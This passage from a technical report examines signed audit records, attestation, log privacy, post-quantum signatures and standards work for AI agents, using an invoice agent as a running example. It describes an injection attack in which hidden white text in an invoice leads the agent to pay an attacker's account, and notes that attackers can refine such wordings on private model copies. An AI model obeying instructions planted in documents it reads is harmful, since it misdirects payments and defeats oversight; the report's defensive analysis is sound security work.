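3. The bank signs a statement that cites the request, the result of each rule, and the outcome: executed, denied or passed to a person, for example.
4. Each side signs an acknowledgement of the other's statement, and either can register the combined record.

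The bank now holds the company's signed request, so the company can't hide the payment. The bank may sign only one outcome per request, so a second payment needs a second request. A refusal leaves the same kind of evidence as a payment. If the agent tried to send 48,000 euros, the company could not later deny the request, and the bank could prove that its limit worked. Older standards for signed business messages, such as AS2, prove that a message arrived but not what the recipient did about it.

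The supplier would gain more from a signed exchange with the company, because the dispute is about the account number on the invoice, which the bank never saw. If the supplier had signed a payment request containing its account number and the company had acknowledged it, either could later prove which number the supplier had given. If a thief altered the request in transit, it would fail the signature check, and the gateway could refuse to pay it.

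This works only when both organisations take part, and Mih expects that for years some partners will be less able to do so than others. The draft therefore lets an exchange go ahead with a party that can't sign, as long as the record is marked as having reduced assurance. A forger would have reason to pose as such a party, so the company has to decide when to accept the mark. It might, for instance, never accept it for a new account number. Either side can also stop halfway. If the bank pays but withholds its signature, the company can register its own half with a note that the bank never answered, which leaves a record of the request but not of the outcome. An acknowledgement shows that a party received a message but doesn't prove that it agreed, and two parties who collude can skip the exchange. The draft has not yet fixed any data formats, so nobody can build compatible versions from it.

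### A correct digest and a misled agent

Suppose instead that someone breaks into a mailbox and adds a line to the supplier's invoice, in white text on a white background, saying that the account has changed and payment should go to the one ending 3317. The agent reads the line and pays that account. The image and the model match their reference values, the certificate names the invoice agent, the order has a valid signature, and the log accepts record 41. Each check confirms the identity of a program, a machine or a document, and the attacker changed only the invoice, which nobody had signed.

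A digest of ordinary code is much more informative than a digest of a model. Someone who reads the source behind IMAGE can work out that a comparison of two account numbers will reject a mismatch, but nobody can read the weights behind MODEL that way. The same weights also give different answers depending on the system prompt, the available tools, the text of the invoice and any randomness in how the server picks words.

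Signed evaluation results, such as the certificates that *Attestable Audit* proposes for a model's weights, would add some evidence about behaviour. But the invoice agent's behaviour depends on more than its weights, so a useful certificate would also need digests of the system prompt, the list of tools, the sampling settings and the test set. Changing any of these gives an untested configuration, so a company that edits its prompt every week would need a new certificate every week.

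Even a certificate for the exact configuration supports only a statistical claim. Suppose the agent resists all n hidden instructions in a test. The highest failure rate p that is still consistent with that result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Even if all 1,000 test attacks fail, the true success rate could still be 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. An attacker can try many wordings, perhaps on a private copy of the same open-weight model, and then send the company only the one that worked. Real attackers also invent instructions unlike any in the test set, and the calculation doesn't cover those.

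Evaluations are therefore better for choosing a model than for judging one payment. For payments, the company can replace the model's decision with a short program that compares the account on the order with the one on file and sends any difference to a person who phones the supplier. This also makes the evidence more useful, because the image digest now identifies code whose effect an expert can determine by reading it, and a two-sided record names the rule and its result. The program protects only decisions that fit a fixed rule. It can't easily judge whether 40 hours of consulting was a reasonable charge, and an agent that approves such invoices remains open to persuasion.

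### Models that outsiders cannot inspect

The invoice agent runs an open-weight model, so the supplier's expert can download the files, recompute MODEL and run tests. With a closed model, even a provider that attests its servers gives customers little more than a digest that identifies the model. If the digest is 4be8… in March and a70c… in April, a customer can tell that the model changed and can confirm that every attested server runs the same one. The customer still can't tell whether the provider fixed a fault or trained the model to favour its business partners.

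An auditor with access to the weights could attach some meaning to the digest. RATS lets anyone the verifier's owner trusts supply reference values. In SCITT, according to Birkholz and colleagues, the issuer of a statement may be an independent auditor or reviewer, and several issuers may agree or disagree about the same artifact. The auditor would compute the digest, test the model, and register a signed statement with the digest, the tests and the date. The customer's verifier would then accept only digests that a chosen auditor has vouched for, or that two out of three auditors have vouched for if the customer doesn't want to depend on one. If an auditor later finds a fault, it registers a new statement under the same issuer and subject, and the customer removes the digest from its list.

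The auditor has to compute the digest from the files it tested. If it copies the digest from the provider's documentation, its signature adds nothing to the provider's own claim. The provider must also run attested servers, because otherwise customers receive no digest to compare with the auditor's.

The outside audits of Apple's and Google's services covered the systems around the models, not how a particular model behaves. A provider that won't show its weights to an auditor could instead use the method in *Attestable Audit*. But the provider would probably also own the building that houses the chips, which matters because these chips can be physically attacked.

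Even an auditor with access to every weight learns little about cases it didn't test, and the provider may be paying for the audit. An honest statement would therefore be narrow, giving only the digest of the model files, the provider's name for them, and the model's score on a particular test. Such a statement would prevent a provider from quietly serving a cheaper model under the audited name, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model has no hidden preference for certain suppliers.

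### Permanent logs and personal data

The records that would best settle the dispute, such as a full conversation record, are also the most sensitive. Suppose the supplier is a sole trader who later asks the company to erase their personal data. EU law grants that right, with exceptions, including one for data needed in legal claims. If the company registered the whole record and the log kept it, the company can't comply, because SCITT requires that nobody can remove a log entry. Toraman defines no way to redact a registered record and advises companies to decide what may be published before they register anything.

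The format also can't enforce Toraman's ban on prompts and secrets in action records, because several fields accept any string. A record with a password in one of those fields would pass every check, so a company needs its own filter before signing.

Registering only a digest solves most of the problem. The record stays in an ordinary database, along with the random value that protects the digest from guessing. When the company deletes both, nobody can match the digest left in the log to a person by trial and error. Whether the digest still counts as personal data is a legal question that probably depends on whether anyone else kept a copy. Erasure also gives a dishonest company an excuse to destroy awkward evidence. A contract could require the company to register each deletion and the reason for it, but the supplier would still need its own copy of the record.

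Toraman's draft doesn't allow a statement to contain only a digest of an action record, because the transparency service has to check the record itself. The record omits the amount and account, but if the log serves full entries, its readers would see that "marta" approved a high-risk payment at 09:10. The draft suggests using opaque identifiers, such as an internal staff number.

Digests and staff numbers don't hide the pattern of activity. The subject stays readable, and in Toraman's draft it is the chain's name, which all of the invoice agent's records share, so a competitor with access to the log could count the company's payments. Mih notes that registering a two-sided record reveals that two organisations did business, and warns that someone could piece together a company's client list from many such records.

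Verification adds to the exposure because Toraman requires a company to present a chain from its first record. A supplier who disputes one payment after a year of 300 payments a month would therefore receive about 3,600 records. Starting a new chain each month would cut this to 300, but the auditor would then have to find out how many chains exist, which brings back the problem of missing records.

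Selective disclosure hides fields within a record. The company hashes each field together with a separate random value, signs the list of digests, and later reveals only some of the fields. The IETF's SD-JWT format works this way, and Mih's draft relies on a companion document for a similar method.

| Field | Value | What the supplier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 4,800 euros | The value and its random value |
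| Account paid | Ending 3317 | The value and its random value |
| Approver | marta | Only the digest |
| Invoice text as the agent read it | Two pages | Only the digest |

The supplier hashes the two revealed fields and finds both hashes in the signed list. But the company chose which fields to reveal, and it withheld the one that would show hidden instructions. Free text is also hard to divide, because the sentence that misled the agent may sit next to someone else's bank details. For a serious dispute, a neutral expert who reads everything under a duty of confidentiality is probably better than a more sophisticated record format.

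### Signatures that have to last for years

An SVID has to resist forgery for about an hour, but record 41 may have to resist it for as long as the company keeps its accounts. If somebody learns in 2031 to compute private keys from public ones for the algorithm that signed the record, the signature will still verify, but so would a forged one. The company could then disown the genuine record by arguing that anyone could have made it.

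On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the announcement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which aim to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, in The Straits Times, reports that the US National Security Agency had called such discoveries a "significant threat" earlier that week.

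Without the names, the public can't tell whether the signatures in the invoice trail are affected. Most of them use elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would break anyway, so a company should plan to replace them. The digests are probably safer. Some versions of SLH-DSA, one of the NIST standards, use SHA-256, so a discovery that leaves all those standards intact is unlikely to have broken SHA-256.

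Some parts of the trail are much closer to the new signatures than others.

| Part | Signatures now | Post-quantum signatures |
|---|---|---|
| COSE envelopes, including SCITT statements and receipts | ES256 in the published examples | Standard since May 2026 |
| SPIFFE tokens | RSA or ECDSA only | Proposal under discussion |
| SPIFFE certificates | The issuing authority's choice | At least one large cloud service accepts them |
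| Toraman's action records | Ed25519 only | Would need a new version of the format |
| Intel's TDX quotes | ECDSA | Depends on Intel, and perhaps on new hardware |

COSE is the furthest along in supporting post-quantum signatures. IETF's *ML-DSA for JSON Object Signing and Encryption (JOSE)* (2026), published as RFC 9964 on 19 May, specifies how to use ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature scheme, in COSE and in the JSON format that JWTs use. SCITT can adopt it without a new specification because it takes its algorithms from COSE. ML-DSA signatures are larger, at 3,309 bytes for the middle security level compared with 64 for ES256. For a log of a million entries, the digests and signature in a receipt would grow from about 700 bytes to about 3,950, which is still small enough for an invoice archive.

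SPIFFE's tokens cannot yet use post-quantum signatures. *JWT-SVID* permits nine algorithms, all RSA or ECDSA, and requires validators to reject any others. *WIT-SVID* has the same list. The rule exists because the freedom to choose algorithms had led to a series of vulnerabilities in JWT software, but it means that every validator needs an update before any program can send a post-quantum token. SPIFFE (2026) announced in its August roadmap that it had begun to add post-quantum algorithms so that implementations would be ready in time. Certificates are further along. Since March, a program outside Amazon's cloud has been able to prove its identity to AWS with an ML-DSA certificate, according to AWS's *IAM Roles Anywhere now supports post-quantum digital certificates* (2026).

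Hardware evidence may be the hardest part to make quantum-resistant. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to prioritize quantum-resistant hardware roots of trust, because these may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A TDX quote carries an ECDSA signature, so a company buying a server now should ask whether the maker can replace that scheme with a firmware update or only with a new chip.

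Moving to ML-DSA alone also carries some risk. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Experts told MeriTalk that it falls far short of breaking either standard, but urged organisations to make their algorithms easy to replace. *PQ/T Hybrid Composite Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (Prabel, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a working-group draft, combines ML-DSA with an elliptic-curve signature, so a forger would have to break both. This seems a sensible precaution for records that must last.

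New algorithms protect only new signatures. An old record needs a further layer of protection while its original signature is still hard to forge:

time of renewal < time when forgery becomes feasible.

A transparency log makes renewal easy. Birkholz and colleagues allow a service to use a different signing algorithm each time it issues a receipt for the same entry. A service could sign its current root with ML-DSA, and that one signature would protect every earlier entry, including the company's original signature on the March payment. Someone who forged a record in 2031 could not insert it among the entries from March 2026, provided somebody had kept a root from that time.

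Renewal covers only what the log contains or cites by digest. The company also has to keep the cited documents and the certificates of the chip maker, the verifier and the identity issuer. It needs proof that each key was valid when the company registered the record, a check that Mih recommends for two-sided records. Toraman's chains fail verification if an agent's key changes partway through, so the company has to close the old chain, register its last digest and start another. It should do so well before any public sign that the signatures can be forged, since whoever first learns to forge them may have good reason to keep it secret.

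## Who is standardising agent audit, and what the law requires

Record 41 will help in a dispute ten years from now only if somebody can still interpret it, so the company wants to know which record format will last. No standards body has chosen one. People at the IETF disagree about which group should choose it, and the laws that require companies to keep records about AI let them choose the format and custodian.

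### SCITT's charter and the agent drafts

An IETF working group may publish only documents that its charter covers. SCITT's charter calls for "a standard format for authenticity data" and excludes formats for the payload's content, such as bills of materials. Users may still log whatever they like. For example, according to the November minutes (IETF, 2025), statements about hardware fit easily into SCITT, but the group couldn't publish anything about them because its charter left out hardware supply chains.

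Most of the agent-record drafts define payload content, such as what "executed" means, which fields describe an approval and how to report a refusal. According to IETF slides from the Vienna meeting in July 2026, CoEvolution, an EU-funded research project, also wants to use SCITT, registering each document in its bill of materials for AI models as a SCITT statement. Gregor Bransky wants to use SCITT for the messages that regulators, open-source projects and manufacturers exchange about security rules.

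The chairs asked whether the group was "almost done" and offered three ways forward.

The group could finish its current documents and close. Its architecture and HTTP interface are complete, and the documents on log types are well advanced. But nobody would then be clearly responsible for adding the requests auditors still lack for fetching a log's latest root and consistency proofs.

Alternatively, the group could write a new charter around the new proposals. Sokolov argued for a limited version, in which SCITT would extend its scope from software and firmware to "accountable digital actions" and write profiles for registration policies. A separate group, possibly a new one, would define mandates, delegation and the rules for judging them. This would keep the log builders involved. But a broader charter that also covered the records themselves would make specialists in log design choose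 among dozens of drafts about payment authority and human approval.

The chairs' last option was an informative registry of use cases and payload formats, which would let other groups use SCITT without officially expanding it. This is probably the least work, but a registry only lists formats, so two formats could still produce different digests of the same payment.

Mih proposed a division that was not among the chairs' options. SCITT would adopt the common rule for turning payloads into signed statements, and agent records, including Mih's own capsules, would go to a proposed group called AUDIT. Mih argued that the rule is within the charter because it defines no content. As a precedent, Mih cited the receipt format for Microsoft's log system, which went from a call for adoption in December 2025 to the IETF's leadership on 1 July 2026 without a new charter. The argument is good but not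 conclusive, because each format must also declare which fields to leave out of its digest, and choosing them requires knowing what the fields mean. Mih also has a stake in the outcome, and told the group that the rule had started in the capsule draft.

By late November the group had adopted another log type and was waiting for a decision on Microsoft's, but it had not adopted any agent format. This is consistent with the option of finishing its current work, but doesn't rule out the other options.

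### AUDIT, a proposed group for agent records

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request for a session to form an IETF group of that name. Kühlewind made the request with Henk Birkholz, who co-wrote much of SCITT and RATS, and Pam Dingle of Microsoft. The session is a BoF ("birds of a feather"), which the IETF uses to find out whether enough people agree on a problem and want to work on it.

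Under the draft charter, an audit must connect user-facing interactions, such as Marta's request and approval, with system-facing ones, such as the agent's call to the bank and its instructions to the sub-agent. Existing logs usually cover only one class, so an investigator has to work out which approval led to which call. AUDIT would define a common data model for both classes and a way to pass audit context along with each request, perhaps in a web header or an access token. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an early version of the accompanying draft, adds references to attestation evidence and log receipts. The group would write profiles of RATS and SCITT for these.

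The charter calls for an architecture, data models, protocol extensions and deployment advice. It excludes auditing policies and compliance frameworks. An AUDIT standard could therefore specify how to record Marta's approval, but whether a company needs one would still depend on regulation or a contract.

Two objections came up early. Thomas Fossati noted a lot of overlap with WIMSE, OAuth, SCITT and RATS, which he called both good and bad. On the SCITT mailing list, Dick Brooks (2026) asked how users, agents and services would prove their identities. Kühlewind replied that the group would rely on identifiers from other groups, and added a sentence to the charter to make this clear. Brooks agreed but wanted an identifier that anyone running a transparency service could check before accepting a statement.

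The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, shortly before the Vienna meeting. AUDIT got its session at the next meeting, in San Francisco in November. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and gave the most time, 30 minutes, to open discussion of the scope and charter. The use cases were an ordinary user, a company setting up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. The session was due to end with questions to the room, but the answers are only advisory. AUDIT can't adopt documents until the IETF's leadership approves a charter, normally after a round of public comment. Until then, the agent-record drafts that Mih would send to AUDIT have no group to adopt them.

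### Agent protocols and discovery

Two other proposals for agent groups had sessions in Vienna. One, agentproto, would standardise how agents communicate. IETF (2026) draft minutes record these shows of hands, which are not binding:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should a group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
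| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The second and third answers are hard to reconcile, since most people supported a charter whose scope they had just rejected. One proponent pointed out that a "no" on scope might have meant the scope was incomplete rather than wrong. The chairs moved the charter revision to a mailing list.

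In one exchange there, Naveed Ihsanullah said that audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible for an agent's actions. The agentproto proposal leaves identity to WIMSE and OAuth, but their credentials expire within minutes or hours and don't name a lasting owner. AUDIT also leaves identity to other groups. Unless one of them addresses ownership, a complete record could trace an action only to a program that no longer exists.

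The other proposal, DAWN, concerns how agents find each other, and its draft scope includes attestation evidence. Hayes (2026), in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*, reports that the session reviewed the charter without adopting it, and blames competing proposals. The news site that published the article appears to use AI reporters.

WIMSE has gone furthest of the existing groups, because it adopted the agent framework by Kasselman and colleagues. The IETF (2026) proceedings from Vienna also list WIMSE talks on workload attestation and on recording delegation at each step, which overlap with the work of RATS and AUDIT.

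### NIST, the ITU and European standards

In the United States, NIST is still collecting requirements. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said standards are normally much more mature when the centre begins such work. NIST wants baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing who delegated a task to them. It will look at consumers as well as companies, partly because people have been giving agents their own passwords. Galluzzo warned about consent exhaustion. If Marta has to approve 300 payments a month one by one, she may stop reading them, and her signed approvals will then be weak evidence that she agreed to each payment.

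The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has set up a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. Its first in-person meeting was scheduled for 30 November and 1 December 2026 in Paris. In a related webinar, covered by Biometric Update, a World Bank specialist said the record of every grant of authority should include who gives it, on whose behalf and to whom, what the holder may do and for how long, and whether the holder may act alone or pass the authority on. Marta approved payments of up to 5,000 euros without saying whether the agent could delegate them, and the agent handed the payment to a sub-agent.

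Several formal standards cover logging for AI more generally.

- ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, asks the organisation to decide when to keep event logs, and at a minimum to keep them while the system is in use.
- ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC were working on it alongside their own draft, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight for the EU AI Act.
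- ETSI's EN 304 223, on baseline security for AI, tells operators to log system and user actions. It also tells developers to release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share, which is the kind of digest the invoice trail needs for its model.

Standards written for the AI Act are voluntary, but once the Commission has listed one in the *Official Journal*, the EU presumes that a company that follows it complies with the matching legal duty. If such a standard required signed logs, companies would have a legal reason to sign theirs, even though the Act itself does not require it.

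### What the laws ask for

| Law | Who must comply | Records or reports | Signed or independently held logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | Permitted |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU; reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Activity records in the product, a bill of materials, reports of attacks | Permitted |
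| US federal software attestation | Suppliers to agencies that ask for it | A signed declaration about development practices | Permitted; only the declaration carries a signature |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier AI developers, since January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | Permitted |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over 500 million dollars in annual revenue, from 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Permitted |
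| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Permitted; only the auditor must be independent |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article specifies in detail what logs must contain at a minimum, such as the time of each use and the database searched, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An authority can demand access to the provider's logs, but the Act gives no such right to a business partner in a payment dispute. A company could meet these duties with an ordinary database that its administrators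 can edit, and could delete the entries after six months unless another law, such as tax law, required it to keep them.

The article probably wouldn't apply to the invoice agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, exam marking and assessing a person's creditworthiness, but not paying suppliers.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these high-risk duties from their original start date of 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Some texts from 2026 give the original date. For example, one of Mih's slides in Vienna, dated 24 July, described Article 12 as enforceable in nine days.

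The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the vendor if the company bought its invoice agent as a software product, but generally not to a company that built the agent for its own use. It requires products to record relevant internal activity, such as access to data or changes to it, and to let the user opt out of this recording. The manufacturer must draw up a bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies, but needn't publish it. After learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, the manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours and provide a fuller assessment two days later, according to Techzine's *When is an SBOM not an SBOM?*. The Act doesn't require SLSA provenance, but it would help the manufacturer quickly identify which releases contain the flawed component.

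In these exchanges, manufacturers also need to authenticate the authorities who supervise products. Bransky suggested that these authorities should have their own system of keys and certificates, so that a manufacturer could tell a real order to withdraw a product from a forged one.

In US federal software purchasing, "attestation" means a declaration of conformity. From 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain forms from software suppliers declaring that they followed NIST's secure development practices, which include keeping provenance data. A company officer signed each form, and a knowingly false statement could be a crime. Suppliers mostly assessed their own compliance. In January 2026, the office withdrew the government-wide rule in memorandum M-26-05, so each agency now decides what assurance to ask for. An agency may still use the form, and could ask for signed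 SLSA provenance in a contract.

The state laws cover developers of the most capable models and harms far larger than a misdirected invoice. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 1 million dollars, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois comes closest to outside checking, with a statute that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Unlike an independently held log, an audit usually relies on records that the developer kept. Registered digests of those records would expose later changes, but not records that the developer left out.

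Financial supervisors may find signed agent records useful before any AI law requires them. QuadX, a UK regulatory consultancy, matched evidence from the Vienna hackathon to 11 obligations under Financial Conduct Authority rules. It graded each match by what a supervisor could verify without trusting the firm. According to Mih's slides, the strongest match was the evidence of delegation, which included test cases where the check rejected an agent's attempt to exceed its authority. The mapping is QuadX's reading of the rules, so a bank that wants to rely on it would still have to ask the regulator.
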